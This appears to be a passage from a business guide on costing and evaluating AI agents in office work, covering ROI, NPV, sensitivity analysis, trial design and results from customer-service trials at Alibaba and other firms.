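The firm is comparing two options over a three-year period. One is a portal, a conventional website where suppliers can look up their own payments. It would cost $150,000 at the start and $40,000 a year to run, and would remove half of the queries, along with the mistakes staff make in answering them.

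The other option is an AI agent that reads each query, looks up the payment and writes the reply. It would cost $120,000 at the start, $30,000 a year in upkeep and $0.30 per query for the model. The agent would complete 70% of queries, and an employee would spend one minute checking each of those. Staff would spend seven minutes on each of the remaining 30%, because they would first have to see what the agent had done. The error rate would stay at 2%.

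| | Present way | Portal | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff answering queries | $240,000 | $120,000 | $84,000 |
| Staff checking replies | – | – | $28,000 |
| Errors | $30,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| Model | – | – | $18,000 |
| Upkeep | – | $40,000 | $30,000 |
| **Total yearly cost** | **$270,000** | **$175,000** | **$190,000** |
| Yearly saving | – | $95,000 | $80,000 |
| Initial outlay | – | $150,000 | $120,000 |
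| Payback period | – | 19 months | 18 months |
| ROI over three years | – | 90% | 100% |
| NPV at 10% a year | – | $86,000 | $79,000 |

The portal's ROI is ($285,000 − $150,000) ÷ $150,000, or 90%. For the NPV, there is a shortcut when the saving is the same every year. The firm can multiply it by the sum of the three discount factors, called the annuity factor:

1 ÷ 1.10 + 1 ÷ 1.10² + 1 ÷ 1.10³ = 2.487

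The portal's NPV is then $95,000 × 2.487 − $150,000, or about $86,000.

### When ROI and NPV disagree

The agent has the higher ROI, but the portal has the higher NPV. ROI measures the gain per dollar invested, while NPV measures the total gain, and the portal is the larger investment. Touro's textbook chapter *Project Scale* gives a similar example of two five-year projects. One costs $3,000 and brings in $1,000 a year, and the other costs $2,000 and brings in $700 a year. The larger project has the higher NPV, at $791 against $654, but the smaller one has the higher rate of return.

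The portal costs $30,000 more than the agent at the start and saves $15,000 more each year. Treated as a separate investment, that extra $30,000 has an ROI of 50% and an NPV of about $7,000. If the firm can borrow or use its own money at 10%, it should build the portal.

The answer may be different if the budget is fixed. *The Profitability Index* (Schill, 2020), a business-school note, discusses ranking projects by their value per dollar when a company cannot afford every project with a positive NPV. If this firm has only $150,000, choosing the agent leaves $30,000 for another project. If that project had an NPV of more than $7,000, the two together would be the better choice.

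The NPVs of the two options are too close to rank them reliably. If the agent completed 72% of queries instead of 70%, it would have the higher NPV.

### How the same agent can return 275% or nothing

The agent's supplier might tell the firm that the agent automates 70% of the work, which would save $168,000 of the $240,000 labour cost. If the supplier then subtracts only the $18,000 for the model, the saving is $150,000 a year and the ROI is 275%.

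This estimate leaves out $28,000 for checking replies, $30,000 for upkeep, and $12,000 for the extra minute that staff spend on each query the agent cannot complete. Subtracting these gives the $80,000 in the table. Leaving them out makes the ROI appear nearly three times its real value, even if all the supplier's figures are accurate.

The firm's estimate could also be too high, because it treats all the staff time saved as money. The agent saves 3,200 hours a year, which is about two jobs at 1,650 working hours each. If one person leaves and the remaining hours are spread thinly among other staff, only about half of the labour saving reduces payroll. The agent then saves $64,000 in labour and costs $48,000 to run, leaving $16,000 a year and an NPV of about −$80,000. The portal saves $60,000 in labour and $15,000 in errors and costs $40,000 to run, leaving $35,000 a year and an NPV of about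 −$63,000. In that case, the firm would do better to keep its present process.

The other half of the freed time may still have some value. The agent would break even only if its 1,600 hours went to work worth at least $20 an hour. That is a fairly low requirement, but a manager should be able to say what that work is.

The agent's return also falls sharply if the firm already has the portal. The portal has taken the easy half of the queries, and suppose the agent can complete only half of the 30,000 harder ones that remain. Without the agent, these cost $135,000 a year. With it, they cost:

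| Yearly cost of the remaining 30,000 queries | With the agent |
|---|---|
| Staff checking 15,000 replies | $10,000 |
| Staff answering 15,000 queries | $70,000 |
| Errors | $15,000 |
| Model | $9,000 |
| Upkeep | $30,000 |
| **Total** | **$134,000** |

The agent saves $1,000 a year, so it would take 120 years to recover its $120,000 cost. This assumes that the harder queries still take six minutes each. If they took nine minutes, the agent would save $31,000 a year but would still take almost four years to pay for itself.

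The result would be similar if the firm already had the agent. Adding the portal would save only another $16,000 a year, because the agent would already be handling most of the easy queries. The portal alone saves $95,000 a year and the agent alone saves $80,000, but the two together save only $96,000. A business case that added the separate figures would overstate the total as $175,000.

### Sensitivity analysis

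Every figure in the example is an estimate, so the firm needs to know which ones could change the decision. It can find out through sensitivity analysis, which means changing the assumptions and recalculating the result. The *Digital and Data Benefits framework* recommends using best, middle and worst cases, for example with AI cutting the time for a task by 15% or by 30%.

Another method is to find break-even points, as with the cost of an error. The UK government calls them switching values. The table shows where the NPV of each option falls to zero when only one assumption changes.

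| Assumption | Portal: estimate | Portal: NPV is zero at | Agent: estimate | Agent: NPV is zero at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial outlay | $150,000 | $236,000 | $120,000 | $199,000 |
| Queries a year | 60,000 | 45,000 | 60,000 | 43,000 |
| Queries removed or completed | 50% | 37% | 70% | 57% |
| Labour saving that is cashable | 100% | 71% | 100% | 75% |
| Error rate with the agent | – | – | 2% | 4.1% |
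| Time to check a reply | – | – | 1 minute | 2.1 minutes |
| Model cost per query | – | – | $0.30 | $0.83 |

The model could cost more than twice as much without making the agent a bad investment. A much smaller fall in the completion rate or in the share of labour that is cashable would make it one, so the firm should focus on testing those two estimates. It could run the agent on a few hundred old queries to estimate the completion rate, and ask managers which posts they would give up.

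Changing one assumption at a time can make a project look safer than it is. Suppose the agent completes 65% of queries, each check takes a minute and a half, and the error rate is 2.5%. Any one of these changes would leave the NPV well above zero, but together they cut the yearly saving to $47,500 and the NPV to about −$2,000. Adding the bank fraud risk of $20,000 a year to the original estimate would have a smaller effect, lowering the agent's NPV from $79,000 to $29,000.

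Such errors rarely cancel out, because people tend to be too optimistic about their own projects. The UK government requires appraisers to raise estimated costs, lengthen timescales and lower estimated benefits at the outset, preferably by the average error in the organisation's past forecasts. Huwyler suggests an error margin of 20% to 30% on the benefits of a new AI system. The agent's NPV is $15,000 if its labour saving is 20% lower than expected, and −$17,000 if the saving is 30% lower. On these figures, the agent is a reasonable but far from certain investment.

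Provost and Ipeirotis advise judging a project by the lowest reasonable level of success that would still make it compelling. At 57%, the agent only breaks even. At 65%, with everything else as planned, its NPV is $49,000. A team would find it easier to show that the agent can reach 65% than to promise 80%.

### Short horizons

The three-year horizon matters as much as most of the assumptions in the table. Over two years, the agent's NPV is $19,000 and the portal's $15,000, so the ranking reverses. Over one year, both lose money.

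Outside infrastructure, building refurbishment and regulation, the UK government normally appraises proposals over ten years, but it accepts shorter periods, such as five years for an IT contract. An appraisal over a shorter period should include the cost of moving to another system at the end. Even three years may be long for an AI agent, since a much better one could appear after 18 months.

The firm may still be able to change the model but keep the test cases and the agent's connections to the firm's own systems. The relevant useful life is that of the parts the firm would have to pay for again.

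If one option lasts longer than another, the firm should compare them over the same period. Suppose the portal works for six years, while the agent needs replacing after three at the same price. Over six years, the portal's NPV is about $264,000, and the two agents' combined NPV is $138,000. If the second agent cost half as much to set up, their combined NPV would rise to $183,000. The portal would still be better, as long as suppliers kept using it and the upkeep stayed at $40,000 a year.

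### The value of waiting

A positive NPV shows that buying now is better than never buying, but not that it is better than buying next year. Waiting has value when the firm cannot recover its upfront spending and expects to learn something that could change its decision.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm's choice between deploying an AI system now, waiting to decide later, and running a pilot first. Deploying brings savings at once, but the system may benefit from only part of the later improvement in AI. Waiting costs nothing up front, but the firm learns little about its own process. A pilot costs money and doesn't bring the full savings, but the firm gains knowledge that makes a later system more valuable.

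In one of Tewari's examples, AI is expected to become 80% better by the second period. If a system installed now can capture a fifth of that improvement, a pilot is the best choice, worth 0.117 in the model's arbitrary units, compared with 0.014 for waiting and −0.098 for deploying. If it can capture four-fifths, deploying is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice. Faster progress makes AI more valuable, but it can also be a reason to delay installing a system that is hard to upgrade. The numbers are illustrative, and Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI companies, but the reasoning follows a long line of research on investments that are hard to reverse.

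A pilot of the supplier agent could pay for itself. Suppose the firm thinks the agent is equally likely to complete 80% or 50% of queries. At 80%, the NPV is about $139,000, and at 50% it is −$40,000. Buying now is worth the average, or $49,000. If the firm runs a pilot for a year first, it can buy the agent only if the pilot shows the 80% rate. Waiting is then worth half of $139,000, discounted by a year, or about $63,000 before the cost of the pilot. A pilot costing $10,000 would leave $53,000, $4,000 more than buying at once. A pilot costing more than about $14,000 would not be worth the delay.

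This calculation assumes that the agent will run for three years whenever it starts. A pilot that produced the same result in a month would be worth more, because the firm would lose less time. A pilot's value also depends on whether its results remain useful. A set of test queries and a list of the exceptions that need human judgement will still help when a new model comes out, but instructions written to get around one model's weaknesses may not.

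If the firm is confident that the agent will complete 70% of queries and save it $80,000 a year in cash, waiting is expensive. Waiting for a cheaper model would gain it little, because the model costs only $18,000 a year and even a free one would raise the yearly saving by less than a quarter. A higher completion rate would help more, since each additional ten percentage points would save another $24,000 a year.

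The firm that already has the portal is clearly right to wait. At the current set-up cost, an agent would have to complete about 90% of the harder queries to break even over three years. If the set-up cost fell to $30,000, perhaps because coding agents did most of the work, 60% would be enough. The firm could write down both thresholds now and run its test queries on a new model every six months.

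## Testing whether the AI system caused the gain

The gain from an AI agent that processes invoices is the difference between how long the invoices take with it and how long the same invoices would have taken without it. A firm that pilots the agent can measure only the first. The easiest estimate of the second is how long invoices took before the launch, but that can be badly wrong.

### Why before-and-after figures mislead

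A change in the mix or number of cases may explain the gain. In the invoice example, ordinary invoices take five minutes and exceptions take 15, so the average is 7.5 minutes when 25% of invoices are exceptions. If a careless supplier goes out of business and exceptions fall to 10%, the average drops to six minutes, although nobody works any faster. Total hours also fall in a quiet month, with or without an agent.

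The AI system often gets the easy cases. If the agent takes the ordinary invoices and the clerk keeps the exceptions, the clerk's average time per invoice doubles to 15 minutes. Comparing that with the agent's average would make the agent look far better than it would against a clerk processing the same ordinary invoices.

People who adopt a tool first are often keener than their colleagues, and they may start using it when they are busy. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) checked for this among programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, using two products without AI. These were a paid GitHub subscription and Docker, a tool for packaging software. In the first week after adoption, programmers' activity was 137% higher with the subscription and 413% higher with Docker, relative to similar programmers. Most of this difference soon disappeared,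 and the study found no lasting effect from the subscription and one of 23% from Docker. A firm that measured only the first few weeks would therefore have greatly overestimated the gain from both products.

Finally, firms often introduce new forms, clean up their data and train staff at the same time as they adopt AI. If a firm starts requiring order numbers in the month it launches the agent, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

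### Random assignment

A randomised trial deals with all of these problems by assigning the AI system to workers or cases at random. If the groups are large enough, they are alike in everything else, including things nobody measured. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* recommends considering this design first, partly because it is easy to control who has access to a digital tool.

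*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an August 2024 trial on Taobao, a shopping site owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Of 647 customer service workers, 302 supervised an AI agent that answered standard questions, and the other 345 kept answering every chat themselves. The agent was suitable for fewer than one chat in ten. Alibaba labelled the suitable chats in both groups, so the researchers could compare the easy chats the agent handled with the same kind of chats handled by people.

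Randomly assigning cases to the AI is usually easier than randomly assigning workers, because a firm has more cases than workers. But the AI can affect the cases it doesn't handle. In the Alibaba trial, workers with the agent gave more attention to their other chats and finished them slightly faster. If the trial had randomized chats instead of workers, every worker would have had some of this benefit, and the comparison would have missed it.

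A small team can test the AI by choosing at random each day which staff will use it. In an example from the UK guidance, twelve officers assess grant applications for 20 working days, and six use the AI each day. That gives 120 officer-days with the AI and 120 without it. (The guidance gives 60 of each, which would be correct for ten days.) However, repeatedly switching between two ways of working may confuse the officers.

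A randomised trial needs a manager willing to withhold the system from some people or cases for a while. It cannot show whether the result would hold for other tasks or a later model, and a short trial misses slow effects, such as clerks forgetting how to handle exceptions. Randomisation also ensures a fair comparison only between the groups that were randomly assigned. To measure how well people handled chats that the agent had passed to them, Wang and colleagues had to find similar chats in the other group, because the chats the agent struggled with were not a random sample.

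### Staggered rollout and difference-in-differences

Many firms introduce a system one office at a time, which gives them a comparison group for almost nothing. Suppose office A gets the invoice agent in April and office B in July. The average labour per invoice, in minutes, is:

| | January–March | April–June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office A, with the agent from April | 8.0 | 5.5 | −2.5 |
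| Office B, still without it | 7.0 | 6.0 | −1.0 |

The before-and-after figure for office A is 2.5 minutes. But office B improved by a minute without the agent, perhaps because suppliers started sending clearer invoices. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

(5.5 − 8.0) − (6.0 − 7.0) = −1.5 minutes

This method is called difference-in-differences. Comparing the offices only in the second quarter would have given a difference of half a minute, because office A started out slower.

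A firm can estimate the AI agent's effect by comparing the change in an office that uses it with the change over the same period in an office that doesn't. This requires measurements from both offices before the launch, and it assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the agent. The firm can check whether the two offices' results rose and fell together in earlier quarters. A local event, such as one office losing its best clerk, could still explain the difference, so comparing several offices is much better than comparing two. The comparison is possible only while some offices don't have the agent.

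If the firm draws lots to decide the order in which offices get the AI system, the rollout becomes a randomised trial. At Alibaba, the workers in the comparison group got the agent the day after the 17-day trial ended, so the company gave up very little by making them wait. Drawing lots matters because people who choose their own start date may choose a busy time. Quispe (2026), in *Coding Beyond Your Training*, used difference-in-differences to compare programmers who had started using Anthropic's Claude Code with those who had not yet started, in a sample of 5,838 who adopted it at different times. The programmers chose when to begin, so the result is weaker evidence than a random order would have given.

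### Matched comparison

When staff already have the system and nobody planned a test, the firm can match each user with a similar non-user. Demirer and colleagues did this with more than 100,000 programmers, pairing each adopter with someone who had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks and was also at work on the adoption date. They took the partner's figures from a year earlier, because programmers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

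Matching needs detailed records from before the adoption, and it can only balance what those records contain. For example, two clerks with identical records may differ in how much they want the new tool to work. If the matches come from an earlier year, the estimate also includes the effects of anything else that changed between the two years and affected only one group.

Demirer and colleagues tested their matched comparison and found that the pairs followed similar trends before adoption. Their estimate for an early code-completion tool agreed with previous randomised experiments. They also ran the comparison on non-AI products, a check that firms could copy. If staff who received new laptops in the spring also seem to process invoices 20% faster than their matched partners, the matching is not good enough.

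### Side-by-side running and self-report

Running the old and new methods on the same cases prevents differences between cases from distorting the comparison. When Schulz and colleagues compared a script with an AI agent, neither could find four of the 69 patients because those four were not registered with the laboratory. If each system had received different patients, those four might have counted against only one of them.

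A firm can also let staff see the AI's answers. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a system that first suggests each step to customer support staff, who accept or correct it. Within two weeks, it starts handling some cases alone. Collecting evidence this way costs little, but it only measures how often staff agree with the AI, and a hurried employee may accept a wrong suggestion that they would never have produced themselves. Running the AI alongside staff also cannot show how much labour the firm will save once people stop doing the work.

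Asking staff how much time they save is the weakest method. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial in 2025 in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI. According to Fortune, the programmers had expected AI to speed them up, and *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) notes that they still thought it had. Staff can reliably report whether they like a system and where it gets in their way, but a time saving is harder to report because they have to estimate how long the same task would have taken without AI.

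### How many cases a test needs

The times for individual cases vary a lot, so a small test can easily miss a real gain. A common rule of thumb for the number of cases in each of two equal groups is:

n ≈ 16σ² ÷ δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the time varies from case to case, and δ is the smallest difference the firm wants to detect. A test of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of δ and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. (The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up, and the two numbers in brackets correspond to those percentages.)

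Suppose a task takes six minutes on average with a standard deviation of six minutes, which is plausible when a few cases take very long. To detect a saving of 10%, or 0.6 minutes, the firm needs 16 × 36 ÷ 0.36 = 1,600 cases per group.

| Saving to detect | Cases per group | Duration at 20 cases a month | Duration at 200 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,600 | 13 years | 16 months |
| 25% | 256 | 2 years | 11 weeks |
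| 50% | 64 | 6 months | 3 weeks |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many cases. A firm therefore cannot measure a modest gain on a task it does 20 times a month, and much bespoke work is done about that rarely. It can still find out whether the AI halves the time. In the invoice example, the agent is supposed to save 5 of the 7.5 minutes an invoice takes. If the standard deviation is also 7.5 minutes, 36 invoices per group would be enough.

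Errors take longer to test than speed because they are rare. For a yes-or-no outcome with an average rate p, σ² is p × (1 − p). Detecting a fall in the error rate from 3% to 2% takes about 3,900 invoices per group, more than three years' worth for this firm. If a smaller test finds no difference in errors, the firm has learned little. If it finds one, the estimate will tend to be too large, because only an unusually large difference stands out from chance in a small test.

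The rule also assumes that the cases are independent, and cases handled by one worker are not. A fast clerk is fast on all of them. If chance assigns workers and each handles m cases, the firm has to multiply n by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between workers. With 100 cases each and a ρ of 5%, the multiplier is about six. The 1,600 cases become about 9,500, from 95 workers in each group. The Alibaba trial covered 680,676 chats, but Wang and colleagues calculated their margins of error as for 647 workers. Assigning cases within each worker's load avoids most of this penalty, since every worker then appears in both groups.

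Past data can reduce the number of cases needed. If a clerk's speed last year, the supplier and the type of invoice together explain half of the variation in how long invoices take, adjusting for them halves the sample. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers making new claims about AI accept only a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, which takes about 70% more cases than accepting a 5% chance. A firm deciding about its own invoices can usually accept 5%, or more if the decision is easy to reverse.

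### What to measure besides speed

An AI system can finish a case quickly by leaving some of the work for later. Alibaba found that customers came back about the same issue within seven days after 43% of chats. If every chat has that chance of leading to another, an issue takes 1.75 chats on average. If the share rose to 49%, an issue would take 1.96 chats, and each chat would have to be about 11% shorter to keep the total time the same.

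Customer ratings are easier to collect but cover fewer cases. Only 17% of the Alibaba chats received one. Wang and colleagues checked that customers in both groups were equally likely to leave a rating. Otherwise, angry customers might be overrepresented in one group.

Some errors are discovered only later. In the UK guidance's grant example, nobody knows for certain which rejected applications were ineligible, so the evaluators count successful appeals. A firm could similarly count supplier complaints, but overpaid suppliers may not complain, so it would also have to check a random sample of payments from both groups.

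Work can also move to other people, so the test should cover everyone whose time is in the baseline. Demirer and colleagues found a much smaller gain in software releases than in pieces of code, because people still had to review and publish what the AI had helped to write.

The best single measure for a business process is usually total cost per correctly finished case, including labour, checking, the model and later corrections. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing one main measure before the trial starts. If a firm tests 20 unrelated measures and the AI affects none of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant difference at the 5% level.

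### Staff who will not work without AI

As people get used to AI, fewer of them are willing to be in the comparison group. METR (2026) had this problem when it repeated its trial from August 2025. It paid 57 programmers $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Some programmers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One programmer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

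These are probably the people and tasks that AI helps most, so leaving them out makes AI look less useful than it is. METR concluded that its new data was unreliable. Cutting pay from $150 an hour probably made the problem worse. Time records had also become less reliable because programmers worked on something else while an agent was running.

METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and tasks chosen by the researchers. A firm has an advantage when it tests AI on work like invoices, because the clerk does not decide which ones arrive. Bespoke work is harder to test because employees can put off a task, such as a board report, until they are allowed to use the AI again. The firm can reduce this problem by listing the tasks and their deadlines before random assignment, and by reporting how many tasks each group left unfinished.

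### Comparison groups that use AI privately

Some people in the comparison group use AI anyway. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) estimates that 13% of the comparison group did so in an online experiment. The researchers found direct evidence for 6% and inferred the other 7% from large blocks of text that appeared suddenly after participants had left the page.

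Not everyone who was offered AI used it, either, so the two groups differed in AI use by only about 70 percentage points. If using AI saves ten minutes, the average difference between the groups will be about seven minutes. Dividing seven by 0.70 gives the ten-minute saving, provided the offer affects people only through their use of AI. Because the difference is 30% smaller, the trial also needs about twice as many people as it would if everyone in one group and no one in the other used AI.

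*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a classroom experiment in which two supervisors in each room watched for forbidden AI use and students were asked about it afterwards. A firm can check its network logs, but these won't show AI use on a clerk's own phone. Asking staff anonymously at the end of the test is probably more useful, as long as nobody gets into trouble for the answer.

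In some trials, everyone can use AI, but only a randomly chosen group receives training or encouragement to use it. The two groups may then use AI at very similar rates, which makes its effect harder to measure. If training raises the share of users from 50% to 70%, the firm needs 25 times as many people to measure the effect as precisely as in a trial where one group always uses AI and the other never does.

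If half the clerks already paste invoices into a chatbot privately, a trial against the firm's current way of working still correctly measures what the new agent would add. The result would be misleading only if the firm presented it as the effect of using AI compared with using none. Under the UK guidance, evaluators should describe exactly what the comparison group does, which would prevent this mistake.

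### Results that go out of date

A trial measures one version of a system, and that version may be out of date by the time the results appear. The Alibaba trial ended in August 2024, and its paper is dated May 2026. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted Claude Code soon after its release and found that the effect was stable for several months, then rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. A trial that ended that October would have underestimated the effect at Christmas.

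Changing the model halfway through a trial mixes the results of two systems, so it is better to keep one version until the end. This is another reason for the firm to run short, repeated tests of large effects rather than a 16-month trial to detect a 10% gain.

After the launch, the firm could still give the clerk a random 5% of invoices, or ten a month. That is enough to check about every four months whether the agent still saves five minutes per invoice, and it costs less than $35 a month in labour.

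### The missing third group

Nearly all trials of AI at work compare people who have it with people who do not. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes the comparison group in the experiments it covers as workers without access to generative AI. The trial that Bojinov registered has about 2,000 employees in four groups, but all the approaches it names use AI. Schulz and colleagues and Průcha and colleagues did compare AI agents with RPA, in separate tests, but neither test measured people doing the same work.

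These trials can show whether AI does better than the present way of working, but not whether it does better than a script. Testing that would take a third group. Each invoice could be randomly assigned to the clerk, to the RPA script with the clerk handling whatever it cannot, or to the AI agent. Based on the earlier figures, labour would average 7.5 minutes per invoice with the clerk alone, 3.75 with the script and 2.5 with the agent.

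A trial without the script would correctly show that the agent cuts labour by two-thirds. The third group would show that the script alone cuts it by half. The agent saves only 1.25 minutes more per invoice than the script, which is not enough to cover the agent's higher cost.

The smaller difference takes more invoices to detect. With a standard deviation of 7.5 minutes, the firm would need 576 invoices per group. Collecting enough for all three groups would take about nine months, compared with less than two weeks for the agent and the clerk alone. The firm would also have to set up both systems before it knew which one to keep. The three-group test makes sense for a company that plans to use the better system in 50 offices. For a single office, it would be cheaper to run a draft of the script on last year's invoices and count how many it gets right.

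The third group can use an alternative without automation. Before a firm can launch an agent that answers questions about parental leave, somebody usually has to find the current policies and throw out the old ones. In a trial with two groups, the measured effect of the AI would include the benefit of that tidying. If a third group of employees got the same documents on an ordinary searchable page, the firm could see how much the agent adds.

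## Results from customer service and office work

Much of the best evidence on AI in business processes comes from customer service, because companies log every chat and can easily choose at random which workers get a new system. None of the main trials subtracts the cost of the AI, so they measure benefits rather than returns. But some compare AI with alternatives beyond purely manual work. At Alibaba, staff already had conventional software, and one online retailer tested the same chatbot against several alternatives.

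### An AI agent at Alibaba

In the August 2024 trial that Wang and colleagues describe, customers on Taobao first dealt with a conventional chatbot that followed fixed rules. Only the problems it could not settle went to staff, who worked through decision trees with prescribed replies. The AI agent took over some of these chats, more than half of them about payments, and followed the same procedures under a worker's supervision. It therefore handled only cases that remained after conventional automation had dealt with the easiest ones, much like the agent in the earlier example of a firm that already had a supplier portal. Only 5.8% of the chats in the trial were suitable for the AI agent.

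The table shows how chats changed for workers who had the agent, relative to workers who handled every chat themselves. "No clear change" means the difference was not statistically significant.

| | Chats suitable for the agent | Other chats | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | −15.5% | −1.8% | −3.1% |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | −0.41 | +0.09 | No clear change |
| Repeat contacts within seven days | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

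(The paper gives slightly different percentages for duration because it reads changes in logarithms as percentages.)

The overall saving was about 14 seconds on an average chat of 462 seconds. Roughly two-thirds of that came from chats in which the agent played no part. Workers usually had three chats open at once, and workers who had the agent switched away from their other customers less often, spending six seconds less per chat attending to someone else.

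Repeat contacts in the agent's chats rose by a significant 2.5 percentage points when Wang and colleagues analysed the data by hour instead of by day. If the share of repeat contacts went from 43% to 45.5%, each problem would take about 5% more chats to settle, which would cancel about a quarter of the time saved on the chats.

### Why angry customers were harder to help

The agent finished only about a third of its chats alone. Software monitored the rest and handed a chat to the worker if the customer's request went beyond what the agent could do, or if the customer seemed frustrated. Workers could also step in on their own initiative. Wang and colleagues compared each kind of chat with similar ones that staff had handled from the start:

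| How the chat went | Share | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished alone | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Handed over because the request was too difficult | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Worker stepped in | 12% | +10% | −3 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Handed over because the customer was frustrated | 9% | +50% | +6 points | −0.93 |

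Customers gave poor ratings even when the agent finished without human help and they had no more reason than usual to come back. Wang and colleagues attribute the ratings to how the agent communicates. A company that mainly wants to solve problems cheaply might accept lower ratings, but one that depends on loyal customers probably would not.

The handovers of frustrated customers went badly partly because they came late. The software usually detected a difficult request early in the chat, but it responded to frustration only after the customer had become quite frustrated. Workers then did less to rescue the conversation. They sent 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with 10.0 when the request had been too difficult, and they asked fewer useful questions and offered fewer concrete solutions. They showed about as much empathy as in other chats. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers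 held back because they thought the customer was already lost.

The pay rules may have made this worse. Alibaba multiplied workers' pay by a quality bonus for ordinary chats, but paid by volume for chats suitable for the agent. A worker who took over a chat with an angry customer would have had little financial reason to spend time on it. The pay rules can't be the whole explanation, since workers put more effort into difficult requests under the same rules.

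The comparison also somewhat exaggerates the damage. Wang and colleagues matched chats partly by how upset the customer sounded in the first message. But the last row includes only chats where the customer became upset later, and some of those customers would have lost patience with a person too. Similarly, the chats that the agent finished alone were probably easier than their matches, so the agent may not account for all of the halving in time.

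Workers who stepped in early did better, which suggests the company could cheaply improve results by setting the software to hand over at the first sign of irritation. More escalations would take more staff time, but each one should be shorter.

### What Alibaba saved

Alibaba paid its remote gig workers per chat, including chats that the agent finished alone, and it also paid to run the agent. The time saved therefore did not lower the company's wage costs during the trial. To lower them, Alibaba would have had to cut the rate for those chats.

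A firm that pays by the hour could save money if it needed fewer hours. A worker with three chats open at once spends roughly 147 seconds of working time on a 462-second chat, which costs $1.63 at the $40 an hour used in the invoice example. A saving of 3.1% is then worth five cents per chat. The agent worked on about one chat in 17, so the firm could spend up to about 90 cents on each of those before losing money. That would cover the model cost of many short chats, but it also has to cover set-up, monitoring and upkeep. If wages are lower, the limit falls in proportion.

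Alibaba built the agent in May 2024, on a language model that the paper does not name. A current model should be able to finish more than a third of its chats alone, so the labour saving today could be much larger. There is less reason to expect better ratings, because in the trial ratings fell even in chats that the agent finished alone.

### Assistants for support staff

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), the best-known study in this field, examined 5,179 support workers at a large American software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant, built on an early version of OpenAI's GPT models, suggested replies during chats, which workers could ignore. Workers with access resolved 14% more problems per hour than those who did not yet have it (15% in the 2025 journal version). New and less skilled workers improved by 34%. The most experienced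 workers improved very little, and the quality of their chats may have fallen.

A 14% gain means that the same problems take about 12% fewer hours. For a worker who costs $40 an hour and works 1,650 hours a year, that time is worth about $675 a month if the firm can use it or stop paying for it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or on how many people the company hired, so they couldn't tell whether it did either. But they found that fewer new workers quit, which saves recruitment and training costs.

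During software failures, when the assistant offered no suggestions, workers who had used it were still faster than they had been before they got it, apparently because they had learned from it. Better training, or a good collection of replies written by the best workers, might therefore have produced part of the same gain, but the study had no group that received either.

Alibaba's trial of an AI assistant comes closer to testing that. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,940 support workers, all with less than a year's experience, who handled returns, refunds and similar problems in January and February 2024. All of them could look up the customer's order and search a library of prepared replies. A random half also got the assistant, built in 2023 on Alibaba's Qwen models, which suggested what the problem was and what to do about it. The control group was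 therefore people working with reasonable conventional software.

The gains over that comparator were small. Workers with the assistant identified the problem 7.9% faster, but the whole chat was only 1.1%, or about five seconds, shorter. Ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, and customers came back with the same problem just as often. Identifying the problem took an average of 36 of the 466 seconds in a chat, so doing it instantly would have shortened the chat by less than 8%, unless the assistant also sped up later steps.

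Workers also used the suggestions in only about one chat in five, and 18% of those with access never used them. Ni and colleagues estimate that using the assistant shortened chats by 4.1% and raised ratings by 0.18 points. But a firm pays for access, so the smaller figures for access are the relevant ones unless it can get more people to use the tool. At $40 an hour, the 1.1% time saving is worth about $60 a month per worker, and less if workers handle several chats at once.

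As in the American study, the weakest workers seemed to gain most. Ratings rose by an estimated 0.81 points among the fifth of workers with the lowest ratings before the trial, and fell by 0.28 among the fifth with the highest. Customers of the highest-rated workers also came back slightly more often. Ni and colleagues found that when these workers used the assistant, they spent more time in other chats and replied more slowly after identifying the problem.

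The true differences are probably smaller. Some workers get low ratings one month because they were unlucky with their customers, and they would do better the next month without any help. The estimated gain for the weakest workers, 0.81 points, is about the same as their entire improvement during the trial, 0.80 points, so the estimate makes no allowance for natural recovery. The loss among the best workers could partly be the same effect in reverse. Before giving the assistant only to beginners, a firm should check how the weakest and strongest workers who didn't have it changed over the same period.

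An assistant also cannot fix the cause of a complaint. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* summarises a year-long experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 support workers and more than 250,000 conversations. Suggested replies helped workers answer 22% faster, and customers who wanted to cancel a subscription became noticeably friendlier. But customers who complained repeatedly, for example about late deliveries, were hardly any happier. For late deliveries, the alternative worth costing is a more reliable delivery service, which would remove the cause of the complaint.

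Customers who had just failed to get help from a chatbot suspected that they were still talking to a machine when a person replied very quickly, and a longer delay improved their mood. A firm that counts faster replies as a benefit in its business case should therefore check that its customers want them.

### One chatbot and several comparators

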